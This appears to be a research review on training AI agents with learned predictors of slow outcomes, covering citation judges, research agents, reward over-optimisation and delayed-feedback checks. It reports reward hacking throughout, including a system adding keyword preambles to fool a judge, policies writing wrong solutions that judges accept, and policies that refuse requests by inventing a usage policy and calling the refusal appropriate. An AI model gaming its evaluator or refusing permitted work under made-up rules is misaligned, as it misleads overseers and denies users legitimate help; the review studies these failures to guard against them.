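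### Predicting citations and future papers

Citations take years to accumulate, but a model can learn to predict them from older papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on pairs of papers from the same field and year, labelled by which one received significantly more citations. The judge supplies the reward for a model that proposes ideas. Matching by field and year stops the judge from simply favouring older papers and larger fields.

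However, the judge learns from titles and abstracts, and abstracts usually report findings, which a new idea doesn't have yet. Successful results probably attract citations, so the agent could learn to describe its ideas as if they had already succeeded.

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trains a model with a learned impact reward. Its evaluation used three language models to compare new ideas with earlier papers, giving more weight to highly cited papers. The trained model's ideas did better than those of a model trained only by imitation. This is evidence that training raised the impact predicted by other language models, but no one has yet checked whether the ideas earn citations.

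*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether a proposal resembles work that researchers later published. The model reads a research question and up to five earlier papers, then writes a proposal. A search finds the ten most similar papers from after the cut-off date, a language model scores each for similarity to the proposal, and the highest score becomes the proposal's score. The training material came from 2024 papers and the comparison papers from 2025. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 63.0 to 69.7.

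The model was trained to imitate proposals reconstructed from published papers, and the similarity score was used only for evaluation. In 60 comparisons with proposals based on real papers, expert judges preferred the model's proposals 25 times and the paper-based ones 25 times, with ten ties. As a reward, the score would favour ideas that other people are about to pursue anyway and undervalue excellent ideas that nobody else would have tried.

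### Training an agent on predicted scores

Programs in machine-learning competitions are the easiest of these targets to check, and Yang and colleagues used them to train research agents. In their method, World Model RL, the agent enters old competitions on the website Kaggle and can revise its program over up to four turns. The true reward is the program's percentile on the original leaderboard. The predictor is a frozen copy of the model that the agent started from, so the agent can't be learning from a stronger model. It reads the competition's description and the agent's program, then writes a prediction of the program's output.

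In symbols, their split of the error into bias and noise is

predicted score = true score + b + ξ,

where b is the bias and ξ is the noise. Suppose a program would reach the 40th percentile, and repeated predictions for it average 55 but range from 45 to 65. The bias is 15 points and the variation around 55 is noise.

Let J* be the best average score any policy can reach. With predicted scores alone, they prove that after T updates the policy's expected shortfall from J* is at most

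(1 − γμ/4)^T Δ₀ + (32M²/μ)B² + (4Lγ/μ)V.

Here Δ₀ is the initial shortfall, B is the largest possible bias, V is the variance of an update based on one group's predicted scores, and γ is the size of each update. L, M and μ are constants that describe the training problem. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the third shrinks when updates are smaller. The second term contains neither T nor γ, so the trainer can reduce it only by making the predictions less biased.

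The proof assumes that whenever the policy falls short of the best score, some small change to it would improve the score by a sufficient amount, which means training can't get stuck. Nobody has shown this for large language models, so the formula is more useful for explaining why bias and noise behave differently than for predicting how well a real agent will do.

### Anchors, correction and weighting

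Yang and colleagues execute roughly 10% of groups and use them as anchors, recording both a predicted and a real score for each program. Once they have 200 pairs of scores, they fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and they refit it after every 64 new pairs. They call the correction monotone because the curve may be flat in places but must never fall.

Suppose the anchors contain equal numbers of programs with predicted scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and their real scores average 10, 30, 24 and 50. The real scores fall between the second and third levels, so the best-fitting curve that never falls assigns both levels 27, the average of 30 and 24. The corrected scores are therefore 10, 27, 27 and 50. In a group with one program at each level, the advantages change from −30, −10, +10 and +30 to −18.5, −1.5, −1.5 and +21.5. The agent no longer gets extra reward for moving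 from 40 to 60, because the real scores did not rise between those levels.

Like Platt scaling, this correction can't reverse the order of two scores. If confident comments lead the predictor to score a poor program above a better one, the poor program will still rank higher after the correction. The proof that the bias fades with training avoids this problem by assuming that the bias depends only on a program's true score, so two equally good programs get the same bias regardless of their comments.

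The second correction gives more weight to the anchors, whose scores have no prediction noise. If two independent estimates of the same update have different variances, the most precise combination weights each by one divided by its variance. Yang and colleagues approximate this by giving each predicted group a weight of 1 and each anchor group a weight of

ρ = 1 + e/e₀,

where e is the current average squared error of the corrected predictions on the anchors and e₀ is its value at the end of a warm-up period. The weight is therefore 2 at first and rises to 3 if the squared error doubles. They keep it between 1 and 4 so that a few anchors can't dominate an update.

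They argue that if the outcome depends on luck that nobody could predict from the program, the anchor groups will get most of the weight and training will become ordinary reinforcement learning. The limit of 4 on an anchor group's weight prevents this, because one anchor group among eight can have at most 4/11 (36%) of the total. The monotone correction is a better safeguard here, because if predicted scores are unrelated to real ones, the fitted curve becomes almost flat and the predicted groups produce almost no training signal.

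### What the corrections achieved

Yang and colleagues trained agents on 45 competitions and tested them on 14 others, as well as on 60 tasks from DSBench, a separate set of data-science problems. The 9-billion-parameter agent's average leaderboard percentiles were as follows:

| Training | Held-out competitions | DSBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Real execution | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
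| Predictions alone | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Uncorrected mixture | 16.8 | 29.5 | – |
| Mixture with weighting only | 18.0 | 31.2 | – |
| Mixture with monotone correction only | 19.4 | 31.7 | – |
| Mixture with both corrections | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Adding some real scores to the predicted ones raised the result on the held-out competitions only from 16.1 to 16.8, while using the same real scores to correct the predictions raised it to 21.6. The monotone correction contributed more than the weighting. This fits the theory, because the formula for the shortfall includes the full bias, whereas small updates reduce the effect of noise.

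The 4-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern on the held-out competitions: 15.2 with real execution, 12.9 with predictions alone and 16.4 with both corrections. These results are good evidence that corrected predictions can replace most real runs, using about 30% of the computation.

It is less clear that predicted scores are better than real execution. In the theory, corrected predictions lead at best to the same final policy as real scores. A prediction can remove some of the luck in a single run, but this seems unlikely to help much when the predictor is a 9-billion-parameter model prompted to imagine a program's output. Yang and colleagues report no margins of error, and with only 14 held-out competitions, the 2.8-point lead could be due to chance.

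They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm, where the predictor estimated progress from images. The success rate rose from 37.4% before reinforcement learning to 38.3% with real outcomes as the reward, 39.2% with predictions and 41.2% with both. The simulator gave the real outcome of every attempt, so this experiment tested whether combining the two kinds of reward helps, not whether predictions can reduce the number of real runs.

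### Adding real results to the predictor's prompt

Lin and colleagues used real results to update the predictor's prompt. Their agent, based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, proposes changes to how small language models are built and trained. GPT-6 Sol, with 100 real results in its prompt, predicts how much each change will help. At three points during training, the researchers run some of the proposals it currently rates highest and add the results to the prompt.

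By default this takes 200 real runs, including the first 100. The agent makes about 24,600 proposals over the same period, so Lin and colleagues test fewer than 1% of them, whereas Yang and colleagues test about 10% of groups.

New results in the prompt can change the order of the predictions, which a monotone correction can't do. The predictor at first predicted a clear gain from a change to the optimiser for Nanochat models, but the change made the models worse. With the original records, proposals of this kind grew from 30% to 79% of the agent's Nanochat proposals. When the first round of tests added the real result, their share fell to 8%. A correction curve based only on the predicted score would have equally lowered the scores of good proposals with the same prediction.

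Lin and colleagues tested the trained agent with real runs on tasks it hadn't trained on. For conventional language models, they measured gains in thousandths of a bit per byte, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The agent's average proposal produced a gain of 17.1, compared with a loss of 7.9 before training. When GPT-6 Sol made the proposals itself, with 300 real results in its prompt, the gain was 6.2, so the agent learned to propose better changes than the model that had scored its proposals. Still, 39% of the trained agent's proposals made the target model worse.

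The choice of which proposals to run also seemed to matter. Testing the highest-rated ones led to the gain of 17.1, while testing randomly chosen ones led to a gain of 10.8. Overestimates do the most damage for top-rated proposals, because training is about to make those more common. But collecting all 200 results before training led to a gain of 14.8. Random tests of the agent's current proposals would probably be at least as useful as tests of older ones, so some of these differences may be due to variation between training runs.

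The extra results kept the predictor useful. With only the original 100 records, its accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, below the 50% expected from guessing. With regular updates, its accuracy stayed at 61% or above.

The 200 real runs and the predictions cost about $40,100, and the reinforcement learning brought the total to $56,100. That is slightly less than the $60,000 cost of collecting 300 real results for GPT-6 Sol's prompt.

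### Results that take months

None of these training runs had to wait long for real results. Yang and colleagues stopped every program after 20 minutes, and Lin and colleagues' experiments took hours. The ideas that each took researchers about 100 hours were used to test a forecaster, not to train an agent. The citation-based methods predict an outcome that takes years to observe, but they were trained on old papers, without any check on how the new ideas turned out.

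Some biology experiments take six months. At that pace, Lin and colleagues' three rounds of testing would add a year and a half if training stopped for each one. If training continued, each round's results would come from testing proposals made by a much earlier version of the agent, and the overrated proposals could have become common long before anyone found out they didn't work.

Outcomes may also be harder to predict outside machine learning. A predictor can read all of a program, which contains most of what determines its score. A plan for a laboratory experiment leaves out much more, such as whether a cell line is contaminated or a protein folds as expected. High accuracy on programs is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for drug candidates.

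Yang and colleagues could easily isolate the effect of delay in their set-up by running the anchor programs as usual but withholding each result for a hundred updates before using it in the corrections. If the agent still matched one trained on real execution, the method would look much more promising for slow experiments.

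## How training against a predictor erodes its accuracy

The third premise for using real predictors was that they stay accurate during training. Suppose the average forecast for the support agent's conversations rises from 80% to 90% during training, but 80% of customers still renew. Training may have favoured conversations whose forecasts happened to be too high. The agent may now write conversations unlike any in the predictor's training records. Or it may have learned to do things that raise the forecast without affecting renewal, such as apologising.

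### Selecting on noise

Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even when the estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero and have independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

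Most judges do better than that. Suppose scores and outcomes, both measured in standard deviations above their averages, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. The highest-scoring of 100 attempts has a score of about 2.5 and an average outcome of 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. Choosing by score is still worthwhile, but the score would be too high by about 1.0 on average if used as a forecast of the outcome.

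Calibration stops forecasts from exceeding outcomes on average. If the trainer multiplies every score by 0.6, the highest-scoring of the first 100 attempts gets a forecast of 1.5, which matches its average outcome. For the highest-scoring of 10,000 attempts, the forecast and average outcome are both about 2.3. Noise still makes selection less effective, because a perfect judge would have found an attempt with an outcome of 2.5 among the first 100, but selecting from more attempts keeps improving the outcome.

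Rewarding predicted outcomes works only while the agent's attempts come from the distribution on which the trainer calibrated the judge. Suppose a judge predicts an 80% chance of renewal for two equally common kinds of conversation. When the agent apologises, 70% of customers renew, and when it fixes the problem, 90% do. The judge is perfectly calibrated, because 80% renew on average. If training makes apologies more common, perhaps because they fit well with other behaviour the judge rewards, the forecast stays at 80% while renewals fall towards 70%.

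One proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stronger condition, that each response's score equals its average true reward given all the predictor's training data. For any policy that relies on the same data, the average true reward then equals the average score, however hard the policy optimises. No real predictor meets this condition for every response a language model could write.

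### Unfamiliar work and misleading features

Suppose the replies in the company's records ran from 50 to 200 words, and customers who received longer ones renewed more often. A predictor trained on those records may extrapolate and give its highest scores to 2,000-word replies, which no customer wants to read. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual result of strong optimisation, which pushes the policy into regions where the evaluator had little training data and superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

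Length can also mislead within the familiar range. If informative replies tend to be long, and customers renew because of the information, then padding a reply from 100 to 150 words raises the forecast without making renewal more likely. The farewells that Meta's chatbot learned are another such feature. If a feature like this also does harm in some other way, the forecast rises while the outcome gets worse, which is known as the surrogate paradox.

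*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites an agent's instructions, with a judge checking the agent's reasoning. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the system added a standard preamble full of them to every answer. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the preamble added nothing of substance.

### Why rare, very large errors are worse

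Suppose a model predicts the revenue from each customer exactly in 99% of conversations, but in the other 1% it misreads a number and predicts far too much. If the conversation with the highest prediction is chosen from five, it is a misread one about 5% of the time. This rises to 63% when choosing from 100 and nearly 100% when choosing from 1,000, so choosing from more conversations eventually becomes no better than choosing at random.

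An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if such errors are independent of the true value and their tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the highest-scoring attempts are on average no better than ordinary ones. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the attempts that reach a required score keeps growing as that score rises.

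Heavy tails also defeat the usual safeguard of keeping the policy close to where it started. Trainers measure the distance in nats with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over what the new policy writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the starting policy's.

Suppose the starting policy gets a score of t with probability 1/t², and training raises that probability to 1/t, which adds about one point to the average score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then 0.04 nats for t = 100 and only 0.0008 for t = 10,000. A policy can therefore raise its average score while barely changing, by producing a vastly overrated output once in 10,000 attempts. If the starting probability were e^−t instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1 nat at either score.

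Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. A predicted chance of renewal can't be heavy-tailed, because it can't exceed 100%. Forecasts of revenue or citations can be heavy-tailed, so trainers should probably cap them.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a predicted one. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on preference labels from the large model. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

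The true reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain was close to

d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n answers, and

d(α − β log d) in reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly the predictor loses its value. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the formula implies that the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The predicted reward continues to rise after the peak, so tracking it does not reveal the decline.

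Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce this curve, because with such noise a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to work outside the predictor's training distribution. Larger predictors had a smaller β, so their value declined more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, although both were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

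Aouad and colleagues add the effect of the amount of training data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the predictor and K is the KL divergence the trainer allows, they prove that the largest possible true gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the results fit the dependence on M well, though log M without the square root fits almost as well for the smallest predictor. The trainer should therefore let the policy move further as the data grow, but only in proportion to log M. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 records would raise the best achievable gain by about 15% if the gain is simply proportional to √log M. The experiments chose among finished answers or reweighted them, so they don't test this for reinforcement learning.

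### Recent measurements

The clearest evidence on agents comes from *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter shopping agent inside a world model that generated the web pages and predicted whether each purchase met the customer's requirements. They replayed the agent's actions in the real test shop to find out which predictions were wrong.

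Between updates 30 and 75, the number of false successes per 1,024 rollouts rose from 37 to 131, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. This difference would be expected if training reinforces errors that increase the agent's reward. After 120 updates, the agent succeeded on 51.5% of real tasks, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained in the real shop.

Errors shared by a whole group cancel out, but correcting the labels changed the advantages in 422 of the 434 groups with at least one wrong label. The reward errors also lowered the agent's success rate by themselves. Mao and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint with either real or predicted rewards, using simulated pages in both cases. After 30 more updates, the agent succeeded 60.0% of the time with real rewards and 51.0% with predicted ones.

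Judges of single answers show how much the predictor's quality matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school maths problems, using only a judge's opinion of each solution as the reward. The results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps were as follows:

| Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
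|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training the same policy on the true answers gave no detectable improvement either, so the strongest judge may not be the reason accuracy stayed flat under it. The weaker judges did cause the drops in accuracy. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points when trained on true answers but had no detectable gain with any judge. Many of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted looked like good work. One correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

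A stronger judge can also fail in ways that are harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design, treating scores from the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss as the truth. Policies trained on judges that answered without reasoning showed the familiar rise and fall in those scores. Policies trained on judges that reasoned kept scoring well even with gpt-oss, but they did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The same strategy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

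Any study that uses a model in place of real outcomes provides weaker evidence, because that model can make the same mistakes as the predictor. Gao and colleagues' curves may therefore understate how much training erodes the predictor's accuracy. Customer renewals are a better test, because the wording of a transcript can't change whether a customer paid.

Even a perfect predictor would not help if the outcome is the wrong target. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained agents with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds, using exact but deliberately flawed rewards. Training widened the gap between the reward the agents received and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted.

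### The exploitability theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a world model can be wrong in some respects and still never mislead an optimiser. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its average total reward in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that a trainer who relies on the model would prefer the worse policy.

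The theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is always exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same value. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises J and lowers Ĵ, the policies before and after it form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings are identical.

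The problem remains even among nearly optimal policies. The same argument applies to two reward functions in one environment, so it also covers a renewal predictor that scores real conversations.

A weaker guarantee is possible if the trainer ignores small mistakes. Call a model ε-exploitable if both differences above exceed ε for some pair of policies. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions: the total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of what happens next, in the worst situation. No pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

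H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here. Errors add up quickly over longer tasks. With the same δ and a horizon of 100 steps, the exact formula allows mistaken preferences of about 50 points, half the maximum total reward of 100.

The guarantee has little practical value for language agents. δ is the error in the worst situation, so a customer simulator that is badly wrong about one rare complaint has a δ near 1 and a safe horizon of barely more than one step. The proofs also assume a finite number of situations that the agent can fully observe, but an agent cannot observe a customer's private plans.

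The theorem doesn't imply that a particular training run will go wrong, either. It shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but the two policies may differ only trivially or be very unlike any that training would produce. Mao and colleagues' world model was clearly imperfect, yet the agent's real success rate rose from 29.5% after 30 updates to 56.5% after 150.

Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce behaviour that the policy never produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a run in which the judge had a flaw, but the policy produced only five answers of the relevant kind in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. A longer run or a different starting policy might have led to exploitation, so a trainer should check how often the policy already produces the kinds of work that the predictor overrates.

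### Penalties and early stopping

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

reward = predicted score − λ log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)],

where π₀ is the starting policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At small distances this gives real protection. By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the old one can't change the renewal rate by more than √(K/2), so 0.02 nats allows a change of at most ten percentage points in either direction. The same limit applies to improvements.

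At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and so provides no protection. In two of Wang's set-ups, the policies had moved between 5 and 16 nats by the time the judges were accepting many more wrong answers. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like early stopping, ending progress sooner without improving the true reward at a given distance. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from a penalty. Both results could depend on the training settings, but together they suggest that a penalty mainly controls how far the policy moves, not whether it moves in a good direction.

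Early stopping avoids the fall if the trainer knows where the peak is, but with ninety-day outcomes, nobody can see the peak during training. A company could estimate it from the renewal rates of earlier releases that were trained to different distances from their starting policies, then stop the next run slightly before the estimated peak. This assumes that the new predictor fails at about the same distance as the old one. Neither remedy reduces the predictor's bias, which sets the lower limit on the shortfall in Yang and colleagues' analysis of research agents.

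### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several predictors. If each of k predictors has an error variance of v and their errors have a correlation of c, the average has an error variance of

v[c + (1 − c)/k].

With c = 0.5, five predictors cut the variance by 40%, and adding more can never cut it by more than half. Predictors trained on the same renewal records will tend to share mistakes, so they may all overrate apologies. Models from different families may share mistakes too, since Liu and colleagues found that an answer that deceived gpt-oss also deceived GPT-4.1.

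Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score instead of the average. If three predictors score a false promise at 90%, 85% and 40%, the agent receives only 40%. One low score is therefore enough to discourage the promise, but a mistakenly low score can also discourage a good new approach.

### Refreshing the predictor

The remaining remedy is to collect outcomes for the current policy's work and retrain the predictor on them. This directly addresses the predictor's unfamiliarity with that work, and it can expose misleading features because the new records include long replies and apologies that didn't lead to renewal.

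Gao and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. If α and β stay the same after each refresh and the distances from each round add together, splitting training into k rounds raises the true reward by βd log k. The peak is also k times as far away and k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best possible gain.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model as the ground truth. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the predictor on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often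 failed to recover.

When Lin and colleagues trained research agents, updating the predictor with new results also kept it useful. But the support agent's trainer would need a year to collect four rounds of new results.

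## Checking the predictor when the outcomes arrive

The fourth premise for using real predictors was that late outcomes can reveal their errors. But by the time the company learns which customers renewed, training may have moved far beyond the version of the agent those customers talked to.

### Backtests, version comparisons and trials

The easiest check is a backtest, which needs only old records. On 1 July, the company would have known the outcomes of conversations held up to 2 April. A fair backtest therefore trains the predictor on those conversations and tests it on conversations from July onwards. This shows whether the forecasts stay accurate through ordinary changes, such as a price rise. Like any test on past conversations, it misses errors that appear only once an agent has learned to write in ways the predictor scores highly.

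A backtest is more informative if the records include a long experiment. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, each with more than a million users. It estimated the later effect of a product change from the early part of each experiment, then compared the estimate with the observed effect. Its method had 59.8% less bias than two simpler forecasts. This tests whether a method can predict the difference a change makes, which is what a reward should be based on. But it covers only two experiments, and neither tested a model that had been training to raise the estimates.

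The next check compares predicted and actual differences between released versions, as OpenAI does for unwanted behaviour. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and counts how often the behaviour appears. After release, it can repeat the count on real conversations. In the GPT-5.4 study described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The full paper reports that in 8 of 11 cases with changes this large, the simulated rate was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was.

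That is encouraging, but unwanted behaviour is visible in the reply itself, unlike a renewal. Comparing renewals between versions can also mislead if something else happens between releases, such as a competitor closing down.

A randomised trial comparing a policy trained on the predictor with the old policy removes that problem. If the agent has learned to apologise instead of fixing things, the trial will show predicted renewals rising without a rise in actual renewals, even if nobody thought to look for apologies. Yang and colleagues did part of this at *The Boston Globe*, where they used a rule learned from predicted revenue to design their second discount experiment.

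Even a trial can miss harm that comes after it ends. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Facebook used fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years.

### Results that are still pending

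Outcomes rarely all arrive on the same day. If customers can renew at any time in the ninety days and the company checks its records after thirty, a customer who will renew next month looks the same as one who never will. Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases. In one public dataset, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), about 59% of purchases and other conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. Counting conversions that haven't happened yet as failures biases the model, while waiting thirty days for all of them leaves it out of date.

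Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, offers a way out. Silence after two days means very little, but silence after 85 days nearly settles the matter. Let p be the chance that a customer ever renews, and let S(t) be the share of eventual renewals that are still to come t days after the conversation. If the customer hasn't renewed by day t, the chance that they still will is

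p·S(t) / [p·S(t) + 1 − p].

Suppose p is 80% and 40% of eventual renewals come after day 30. A customer who hasn't renewed by then still has a 62% chance of renewing, and the predictor should train on a label of 0.62 instead of 0. If only 2% of renewals come after day 85, the label for a customer who hasn't renewed by then falls to 0.07.

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced a second model that learns the delay alongside the model that predicts the outcome. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) sorted delays into daily slots to avoid assuming that they follow a particular curve.

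A company that estimates total renewals from early ones can mistake faster renewals for more renewals. Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers eventually renew, and with the old agent 60% of those renewals come within thirty days. The company sees 480 renewals, divides by 0.6 and correctly estimates 800. A new agent then reminds people to renew, so 66% of the same 800 renewals come within thirty days. The company sees 528, divides by 0.6 again and wrongly concludes that the renewal rate has risen from 80% to 88%. It should therefore estimate the delays again for each version of the agent, which takes at least one full ninety-day wait.

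### Outcomes for only some of the work

Other outcomes never arrive because nobody used the work. If the support agent hands every conversation with a low forecast to a person, the company never finds out how those customers would have responded to the agent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether someone detained before trial would have turned up. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system then come from the system that the new one is meant to improve.

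More data of this kind may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's model rejects the 90% who share some characteristic. The lender sees only the other 10% repay. Retraining on those loans pushes the model as far as possible towards rejecting the 90%, whereas a model trained on all the outcomes would accept everybody.

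Their remedy keeps the rejected cases in the training data. The lender specifies a range for the chance of repayment in place of each missing outcome, and the model trains against the worst case in that range. In their lending simulations, this gave results close to those from training with every outcome. The guarantee weakens as the share of missing outcomes grows and as the ranges widen. If the support agent hands over 20% of its conversations, and its renewal rate on those could be anything from 50% to 90%, the company can narrow the overall rate only to a range eight points wide.

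The company could narrow that range by letting the agent keep a small random share of the conversations it would normally hand over. Some of those customers will get worse service, so this suits invoice problems better than medical ones.

### Old versions and leaked answers

An outcome that arrives too late to update the policy directly can still train the predictor, which has to learn how conversations relate to renewals regardless of which policy produced them. This works only while the old conversations resemble the new ones. It is more dependable to keep a frozen copy of each release talking to a small random group of customers until their outcomes arrive.

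A new agent also keeps affecting customers after the early measurements end, because they write in again and get the same agent. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that a surrogate index misses this continued effect. An index built from two weeks of behaviour estimates what would happen if customers had the new agent for two weeks and the old one after that. The paper's alternative uses the experiment to estimate how customers change from one period to the next while they have the new agent, then projects those changes forward. It assumes that the pattern of change persists and that the company records everything about customers that affects it.

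Another weakness of backtests is that the predictor may have had access to the outcomes. With private renewal records, the most likely source of a leak is the company's own database. If someone marks an account as "closing" a month after the conversation, and the backtest reads the current version of the account, the forecasts will look more accurate than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions the same problem in finance. Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many data services don't report the original figures. The company can prevent this kind of leak by saving a copy of everything the predictor would have read on the day of the conversation.

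Public outcomes, such as research results, can leak to a language model through its training data. Developers publish training cutoff dates, but Paleka and colleagues consider them unreliable and treat the model's release date as the safe limit. Many evaluators look for leaks by comparing scores on events before and after the cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because models know more about the period close to their training.

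They propose two better tests. Without a leak, the model's knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff suggests one. Alternatively, the evaluator can compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. Partial leaks are worth looking for too. A forecast of 60% for something that then happens has a squared error of 0.16. If a faint memory of the answer moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

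### Correcting the average forecast

Suppose the company has forecasts for 10,000 conversations and outcomes for 1,000 of them. Using the forecasts alone risks bias, and using the outcomes alone wastes information. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

corrected average = average forecast + average of (outcome − forecast),

where the first average covers all the conversations and the second covers a random sample with known outcomes.

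The 10,000 forecasts average 0.86. Among the 1,000 conversations whose outcomes have arrived, the forecasts average 0.85 and the renewal rate is 0.81. The predictor was four percentage points too high on average for these conversations, so the corrected estimate is 0.86 + (0.81 − 0.85) = 0.82. If these 1,000 conversations are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the predictor is.

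The error bar depends almost entirely on the 1,000. If v_f is the variance of the forecasts and v_e the variance of their errors, the standard error is roughly

√(v_f/10,000 + v_e/1,000).

With standard deviations of 0.20 for the forecasts and 0.34 for the errors, the 95% interval is 82% plus or minus 2.1 points. Increasing the number of forecasts from 10,000 to 40,000 leaves the margin at 2.1 points, while increasing the number of outcomes from 1,000 to 4,000 cuts it to 1.1. The 1,000 outcomes alone would have given 81% plus or minus 2.4 points. The forecasts narrow the interval only slightly because individual renewals are mostly unpredictable.

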